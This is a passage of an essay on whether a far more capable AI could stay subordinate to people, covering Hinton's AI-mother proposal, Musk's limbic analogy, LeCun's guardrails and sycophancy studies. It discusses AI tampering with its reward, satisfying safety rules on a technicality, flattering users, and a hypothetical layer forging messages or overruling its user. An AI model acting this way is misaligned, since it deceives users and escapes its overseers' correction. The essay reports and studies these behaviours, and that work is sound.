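Even when everything goes well, a baby controls less than Hinton's phrase suggests. It can get its mother out of bed, but she decides when it gets its injections and whether it may play with scissors. Hinton seems content with this. TechCentral.ie quotes him as saying that people need AI mothers rather than assistants, because "you can't fire your mother". He is therefore giving up AI that follows people's orders in exchange for AI that acts for their good, at least over anything that matters. Musk wanted people to be the source of will, but a baby has little influence over what its mother decides.

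### A first attempt to build it

When an interviewer asked Hinton in November 2025 whether anyone had started work on his proposal, he replied, "Not really." Balogh (2026) tries to start that work in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, but treats the AI as the child because it would first have to learn to care.

In Balogh's tiny simulated world, a few people get thirsty and ask for water. One program, the child, can bring them water or continue a task of its own that earns it a reward. Sometimes the water is poisoned and needs replacing first. While a second program, the mother, is present, it stops harmful actions, and the child learns to reproduce its judgements. The mother then leaves, and the reward for the child's own task grows.

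The most useful result compares three ways to build concern for others into a decision. One is to multiply the value of a harmful action by a small number, but with a multiplier of 0.2, an action worth 100 still counts as 20 and beats a harmless one worth 10. Subtracting a fixed penalty of 95 would be enough there, but not if the harmful action were worth 200. Balogh proves that no positive multiplier works for arbitrarily large rewards, and that a fixed penalty works only if the rewards have a limit. A veto, which removes harmful actions before the program compares rewards, works however large the rewards become.

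In a second small world, the program had to choose what to say to people. Networks with Balogh's protections completed all 270 conversations without a harmful word, even after further training pushed their internal representations of harmless and harmful replies closer together.

These guarantees require a correct model of the world, a complete description of what counts as harm, and a veto that the program can't alter. Balogh did not test the most important case, a child more capable than its mother, and has no general result showing that the child would choose to keep its care. Hinton's claim about the mother who wouldn't give up her instinct therefore remains untested in that case.

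### Are the cortex and the drives a second case?

If the simpler parts of the brain really steer the cortex, as in Musk's example, Hinton is wrong that mother and baby are the only case. But Hinton's example depends on Musk's. A mother gets up because the crying acts on her drives, and she then uses her cortex to work out whether the baby is hungry or has a fever. If her drives didn't steer her cortex, the baby could cry all night without result.

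For a separate machine, Hinton's case is the better guide, because a mother and her baby have separate bodies and brains. Musk's has the advantage that hunger influences the cortex for life, whereas a baby's influence over its mother weakens as it learns to look after itself. But a child gradually catches up with its mother in capability, while a digital layer would move further ahead of the person.

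Natural selection gave mothers the drive to care for their babies and wired the hypothalamus to the rest of the brain. People who wanted an AI to care for them as a mother does, or to serve them as the cortex is said to serve the hypothalamus, would have to build that relationship themselves, so both comparisons lead to the same engineering problem.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, has said that most people have no problem leading groups of people smarter than themselves, and that political, business and military leaders often have cleverer advisers (Harrison Dupré, *Meta's Head of AI Has Some Interesting Beliefs About Dominance and Submission*). These examples show that intelligence and the wish to be in charge are separate. But a president's advisers are only a little cleverer than she is, they need their salaries and fear prison, and she can dismiss them.

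### LeCun's hard-wired objectives

LeCun described Hinton's proposal as a simplified version of his own. In slides for a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) noted that objectives, or drives, govern the behaviour of people and animals, and he wants to build machines that work the same way. The machine would predict the outcome of each possible sequence of actions, then choose the one that best achieved the objective people had given it, subject to built-in guardrails. According to The Decoder, the guardrails would include subservience to humans, empathy, and many simple rules, such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife.

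Unlike training by approval, a guardrail that applies whenever the machine makes a plan doesn't depend on the machine having learned the right lesson. Like Balogh's veto, it can exclude an action however much reward the action would bring. If the guardrail recognized tampering, the layer in the toy example could consider ten million plans and still choose honest help.

A hard-wired guardrail works only if the machine can recognize the situations it covers. A camera can detect a person near a knife, but nobody has written a test for empathy, or for the difference between persuading a user and manipulating her. A machine that searches more widely will also find more plans that the test misjudges. The brain's innate circuits have the same difficulty recognizing debts and colleagues. They seem to rely on what the cortex has learned, but a guardrail that relied on the machine's own learned concepts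 would no longer be entirely hard-wired.

LeCun would answer that engineers don't need perfection at the outset. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports his comparison with aeroplanes, which became very safe through careful engineering and regulation. In his argument, early machines would be weak enough for people to find and fix bad guardrails. This is persuasive as long as failures are visible and survivable. But an AI could search for plans that satisfy its safety rules on a technicality, which an aeroplane doesn't do. The toy example shows how a rule can look sound through years of testing and then fail when the AI gets better at searching.

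### Copying human social drives

Byrnes wants to know how the brain makes people care about one another, so that engineers could build something similar. In Asterisk, Marblestone suggests comparing the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts to find which simple signals lead an animal to become friendly. He thinks Byrnes's framework could turn Hinton's idea into a real, though speculative, research programme.

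Of the three proposals, this one has the best evidence that its goal is achievable. Billions of people have learned to care about others, and if Byrnes is right, circuits that have no concept of a friend directed that learning. His thought assessors would also provide a way to link a simple signal to a complicated idea, which LeCun's guardrails lack.

The plan makes most sense if future AI resembles the brain, with a learner that continues to learn and a separate source of rewards. Byrnes expects this, but many AI researchers think language models can keep improving without this design. If they are right, his account of the brain will be much less useful. Marblestone concedes that even a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might not apply to a superintelligence.

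Human social drives also don't reliably make people treat others well. People with ordinary social drives have run slave plantations, and those who gain great power over others often treat them worse. Byrnes could reply that a machine with the conscience of a decent person would still be far better than one with none, and that engineers might leave out spite and envy. Nobody yet knows whether they could leave those out and keep the conscience intact.

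Musk's argument in particular faces a further difficulty, because people who care about each other are not subordinate to each other. A good friend has needs of her own and will refuse to lend money to a gambler. If Byrnes's project succeeded, the digital layer might be an excellent companion but serve people's drives poorly. Many people would prefer that, but it isn't how Musk says the cortex relates to the limbic system.

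### Possible, and perhaps designable

The evidence is consistent with a much more capable layer staying subordinate. Mothers get up for their babies, and stronger models trained by weaker ones have outperformed them. None of the evidence suggests that greater capability alone would make a layer stop serving a less capable one.

A far more capable layer would probably stay subordinate only if some pressure kept favouring helpful systems as they improved. The novelist Samuel Butler suggested in the nineteenth century that machines might treat people kindly because the machines depended on them. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) explores this idea with a mathematical model in which AI systems sometimes fail and people restore them. If people restore the helpful ones first, helpfulness can spread even when it slows an AI's reproduction in normal times. But this effect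 lasts only while people keep choosing the helpful systems and AI still needs people to restore it. That dependence is likely to weaken as AI becomes more capable, and a sufficiently independent AI population can keep growing while the human one declines.

Engineers do not yet know whether they could design a layer that stayed subordinate. They have partial methods, such as closing loopholes, capping rewards and using vetoes in place of penalties. So far they have tried these on systems that people can still check, or in simulated worlds with a few inhabitants who need water. A convincing demonstration would require a system that understood how to tamper with its reward, stood to gain a great deal by doing so, and still left the reward alone as it became more capable than its testers. The testers would also need a way to confirm that it had not tampered with the reward, which may be harder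 than building the system.

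## Whether serving drives is serving people

Even if engineers manage to keep a far more capable layer permanently subordinate, it matters what that layer serves. In the hopeful case Musk described in 2024, the AI would be "simply trying to make the human limbic system happy", and it isn't obvious that this would be good for the person.

### Fridman's objection and Musk's replies

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Fridman immediately replied to Musk that human will seemed to involve more than the limbic system, and gave the wish for power as an example. Musk thought that was limbic too. Fridman then said that people also want to work together to relieve suffering. Musk replied that some people do, but not everybody. Fridman suggested that these other motives could give an AI its objective, and Musk acknowledged that some goals are "fairly cerebral, or higher level", such as finding the meaning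 of life and understanding the universe.

These replies are hard to combine. If the wish for power is limbic, curiosity and the wish to relieve suffering may be too, and making the limbic system happy would mean giving people whatever they care about. But if the cortex has some goals of its own, an AI that served only the limbic system would neglect them, including the goal Musk chose for his own company.

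### Wanting to want something else

*Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, a 1971 paper by the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, distinguishes first-order from second-order desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, such as a drink. A second-order desire is a desire about one's desires, such as the wish not to want a drink. Frankfurt was most interested in second-order volitions, in which someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves him to act. His example of a second-order desire without such a volition is a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving in order to understand them better, but doesn't want it to make him take the drug.

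Frankfurt thought that second-order volitions are essential to being a person. He called creatures without them, such as animals and very young children, wantons. A wanton may have conflicting desires, but it doesn't care which one it acts on.

An unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to win. Frankfurt holds that when the addict takes the drug anyway, he can truthfully say that the force that moved him was not his own.

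Suppose an unwilling addict, whose drug is alcohol, has a digital layer. On Sunday he tells it he wants to stop drinking. At ten on Thursday evening, alone, he tells it to order whisky. If the layer served his craving, it would place the order, and if it could predict cravings, it might have had a bottle delivered before he asked. A layer that served the man might remind him of what he said on Sunday, offer to ring his brother, or hold the order until morning.

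Both layers would be following an instruction he had really given and satisfying one of his desires, so service by command and service by result are each compatible with helping him drink and with helping him stop. The layer also could not decide by measuring how much he wants the whisky, because he might want it just as much if he had thought it over and changed his mind. He could reduce the problem by saying on Sunday how he wants to be treated on Thursday, much as the two women in the eating trial agreed to an implant that would oppose their later cravings.

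The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that second-order desires are just more desires, and that Frankfurt hadn't explained why they should have any special authority. A second-order desire can also be more dangerous than the desire it opposes. A woman with anorexia may fervently wish that she never felt hungry, but her hunger protects her health, and an AI layer that deferred to her second-order desire would help her starve. Frankfurt's distinction shows that satisfying a drive can mean working against the person who has it, but it doesn't provide a rule for telling when.

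### Wanting without liking

In the 2024 conversation, Musk said that most sex is for joy "or whatever, dopamine release", as if these were the same thing. Kent Berridge, who helped to show that rats will suddenly approach a cue for salt, has long argued that they are different. In his account, partly separate brain mechanisms produce *wanting*, which draws an animal towards something, and *liking*, the pleasure of getting it.

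Rats can't report pleasure, so Berridge judges it from their faces. They lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one, and newborn babies do much the same. In the 1990s Berridge and Terry Robinson destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the striatum in a group of rats. The rats stopped feeding themselves, but they still licked their lips as much as normal rats when the researchers put sugar solution in their mouths. In 2000 Cindy Wyvell and Berridge raised dopamine in rats by injecting amphetamine into the nucleus accumbens. A cue for sugar then made the rats work much harder to get it, but they showed no more pleasure when it arrived.

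In a 2020 study, Shelley Warlow, Erin Naffziger and Berridge used light to activate neurons in the amygdala whenever a rat touched a metal rod that gave it an electric shock. The rats kept returning to touch the rod, so an animal can apparently come to want something that only hurts it.

Lip-licking is an indirect measure of pleasure, and in ordinary life people mostly like what they want. But Robinson and Berridge have argued since 1993 that in addiction wanting grows while liking doesn't, which would explain why some people pursue a drug they barely enjoy any more.

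For a digital layer, the difference between wanting something and enjoying it would matter most in choosing what to measure. Clicks, purchases and return visits record what people were drawn to. A layer that learned from them might become extremely good at creating wants in its user, who could then spend her evenings pursuing things that gave her little pleasure.

### The experience machine

Measuring pleasure instead would lead to a different problem. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they chose. Someone could float in a tank with electrodes attached to his brain and believe he was writing a great novel or making a friend, without knowing he was in the tank. Every two years he could come out briefly to choose his next experiences.

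Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug into the experience machine. He argued that we want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. We also want to be a certain kind of person, and a man floating in a tank is neither brave nor kind. Finally, we want contact with a reality that people did not make up. If Nozick is right, an AI layer could give its user constant pleasure and still deprive her of most of what she wanted.

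Most people say they would refuse. In a study Dan Weijers published in 2014, 84 per cent of students given a version of the choice declined to connect. But attachment to the life they already have may explain some of these refusals. In 2010 Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along and could now leave it. When he told them nothing about the life outside, only about half wanted to leave. Even so, those students were willing to exchange a pleasant life for an unknown one, which a person who cared only about her experiences would have no reason to do.

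### Software that people approve of

Companies can't yet measure people's pleasure directly, so they ask users what they approve of. Training on that approval can make a model flatter them, and the best-documented case is the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), training on users' ratings was one of several changes in the update, each of which had looked like an improvement. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

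Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. But the small number of users who tried it liked it, its scores on other tests looked good, and no test measured flattery. OpenAI sided with the users. It recognised only after the release that the model would also feed people's anger and urge them to act on impulse.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let people choose among several personalities.

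Milder flattery is common. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 models endorsed people's actions about 50 per cent more often than human advisers did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from an internet forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts where other members had judged the poster to be at fault. On average, the models took the poster's side in 51 per cent of these cases.

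Cheng and colleagues asked 800 volunteers to discuss a real conflict of their own with an AI for eight rounds. Half of them got an AI that took their side. Afterwards, these volunteers rated themselves about one point more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than the others rated themselves. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the AI's answers 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more, and were readier to use it again. The effects on judgement were larger in a separate experiment, in which 804 people read about an imaginary quarrel.

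The volunteers reported what they intended to do, and nobody checked whether they apologised. It's also unclear how much of the effect came from the flattery and how much from the other AI not taking their side. The forum's verdicts are only the opinions of strangers who heard one side. But the results are what we would expect if the wish to feel in the right had outweighed the wish to get on with other people. The volunteers who used the flattering AI were also more satisfied than the others.

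An assistant may please its users this much without special instructions. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people held short discussions with an ordinary AI, one of two flattering versions, or one told to be objective. They rated the objective AI lowest. Its satisfaction score averaged 3.76, against 4.41 for the ordinary AI, and its trust score averaged 3.73, against 4.26. The ordinary AI's ratings did not differ significantly from those of the flattering versions.

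Being told you're right can also do good. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), which analyzed users' discussions of ChatGPT, found that some complained its praise had become meaningless, while others credited its support with improving their mental health. These posts can't show how common either experience is, or whether the people who improved would have done so anyway.

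### Weeks with a chatbot

A single conversation provides little evidence about a layer that would be present all day. A few trials have followed people for weeks, and their results are less dramatic than worries about AI companions would suggest.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues describe one of the largest experiments on the psychosocial effects of chatbot use. Over four weeks, 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers assigned some of them to type and others to talk with a chatbot that had a neutral or an engaging voice. They also varied whether the conversations were personal, impersonal or open-ended. Neither the way people communicated nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the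 AI or problematic use.

However, participants who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on these measures, whatever group they were in. Heavy use may have made them lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the trial can't show how they would have done without one.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, did include such a comparison. They assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, an app that people use as a friend or partner, or to play word games, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Overall, the chatbot had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships. People who more strongly wanted company tended to see the chatbot as more human, and people who saw it as more human reported larger effects on their relationships, though the measure counted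 helpful and harmful effects alike. With so few participants, the trial could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test of flattery over time in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering AI, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no AI. Those with an AI had twelve conversations with it about personal matters over three weeks. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so that agreement might do harm.

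| Outcome | Flattering AI compared with neutral AI |
|---|---|
| How much more understood people felt by others than by the AI | 0.13 points, against 0.56 |
| Satisfaction with social life, out of 7 | 5.51, against 5.70 |
| Time spent with other people | No significant difference |
| Feeling understood by other people | No significant difference |
| Intellectual humility | No significant difference |
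| Rating oneself above the average person | No significant difference |

The flattering AI also had no distinctive effect on people's emotional well-being. People felt better after each conversation, and over the three weeks they felt increasingly understood by the AI, though it kept no memory between conversations. The difference in social satisfaction was a fifth of a point, on a measure the researchers listed in advance as exploratory. That difference would matter if it grew over years of use, but nobody knows whether it does.

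Ibrahim and colleagues also report a result that fits poorly with the experiment on quarrels. In a study of 1,099 people, talking once with a flattering AI about a conflict did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's point of view less, than talking with a neutral AI did. Some of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore depend on what they compared the flattery with.

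Finally, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try the flattering, neutral and challenging AIs without labels and pick the one they would most like to keep talking to. The flattering AI was chosen by 54.6 per cent, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Offering a choice of personalities, as OpenAI proposed, would therefore probably leave many people with the flattering one.

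In these experiments the AIs gave people something they wanted, which supports service by result for one drive at a time. Researchers have measured only small harms in ordinary users. But people's approval was a poor guide to what helped them, and these systems could only type or talk. A brain layer that could read its user's reactions as they happened would have a far better record of what pleased her.

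### If kindness is a drive too

A defender of Musk could say that the argument so far treats the limbic system as only a craving for things like whisky and praise. If Byrnes is right that compassion, curiosity and loyalty are also innate drives, an AI that served every drive would be doing something much more worthwhile, such as helping a woman look after her father, learn Portuguese and keep a promise to a friend. It would also serve Fridman's wish to relieve suffering and Musk's wish to understand the universe.

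This is the best answer available to Musk, and it makes the picture much less bleak. A layer that served all of a person's drives would have to take into account that flattering her had lost her a friend. It would also have some reason to keep the man from his whisky, because he loves his children as well as the drink.

But the better drives are mostly about things outside the person who has them. If a woman's sister is seriously ill, she wants her sister to recover. Good news would relieve her even if it were false, so a layer that aimed at her relief could forge messages from the hospital. Serving her compassion means helping the sister, which may leave the woman tired and worried for months. The word "happy" in Musk's phrase therefore has to be dropped, or has to mean something closer to getting what one cares about.

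Serving every drive would also mean serving spite, envy and the wish to dominate. More than eight billion people have limbic systems, and many of them want things at one another's expense, which Musk's phrase "the human limbic system" obscures. If two neighbours each wanted to humiliate the other, and each had a layer devoted to satisfying their drives, serving those drives better would make the feud worse.

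### Who weighs the drives

Even one person's drives conflict. A woman who has quarrelled with her sister wants to feel that she was right, but she also wants to reconcile. The layer can't fully satisfy both wishes, so it needs some way to weigh them.

When a person's wishes conflict, the AI could follow the one that is stronger tonight, in which case it will probably tell her that she was right. It could instead consider how satisfied she is likely to be in the long run, as OpenAI proposed to do with its users. Somebody would then have to decide whether the long run is a month or ten years, and how much weight to give her misery tonight. At present, the company that trains the model makes such decisions.

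Or the layer could ask her, which seems the most respectful course and fits Frankfurt's idea that a person is someone who cares which of her desires she acts on. But her answer would depend on how the layer described the quarrel. In the experiments on quarrels, the flattering AI was less likely to mention the other person at all. If the layer left the sister out of its account, it could determine the woman's decision even while leaving the choice to her.

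In Musk's own comparison, the more intelligent part weighs the drives, at least some of the time. In an earlier conversation on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2023, Fridman asked him whether greater intelligence brings greater control over violent instincts. Musk said it does, and that people control their limbic instinct for violence better than chimpanzees do. If the cortex may overrule a drive for the sake of the whole person, a digital layer in the same position might overrule the person, just as her cortex overrules her anger when she holds her temper.

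She might be glad of that on some evenings. The man who asked for help on Sunday may be grateful on Friday morning that no whisky came. But he had said beforehand which of his desires he wanted to prevail. If he also left that choice to the layer, and stopped caring what it chose, he would be much closer to Frankfurt's wanton, even if its choices were good for him.
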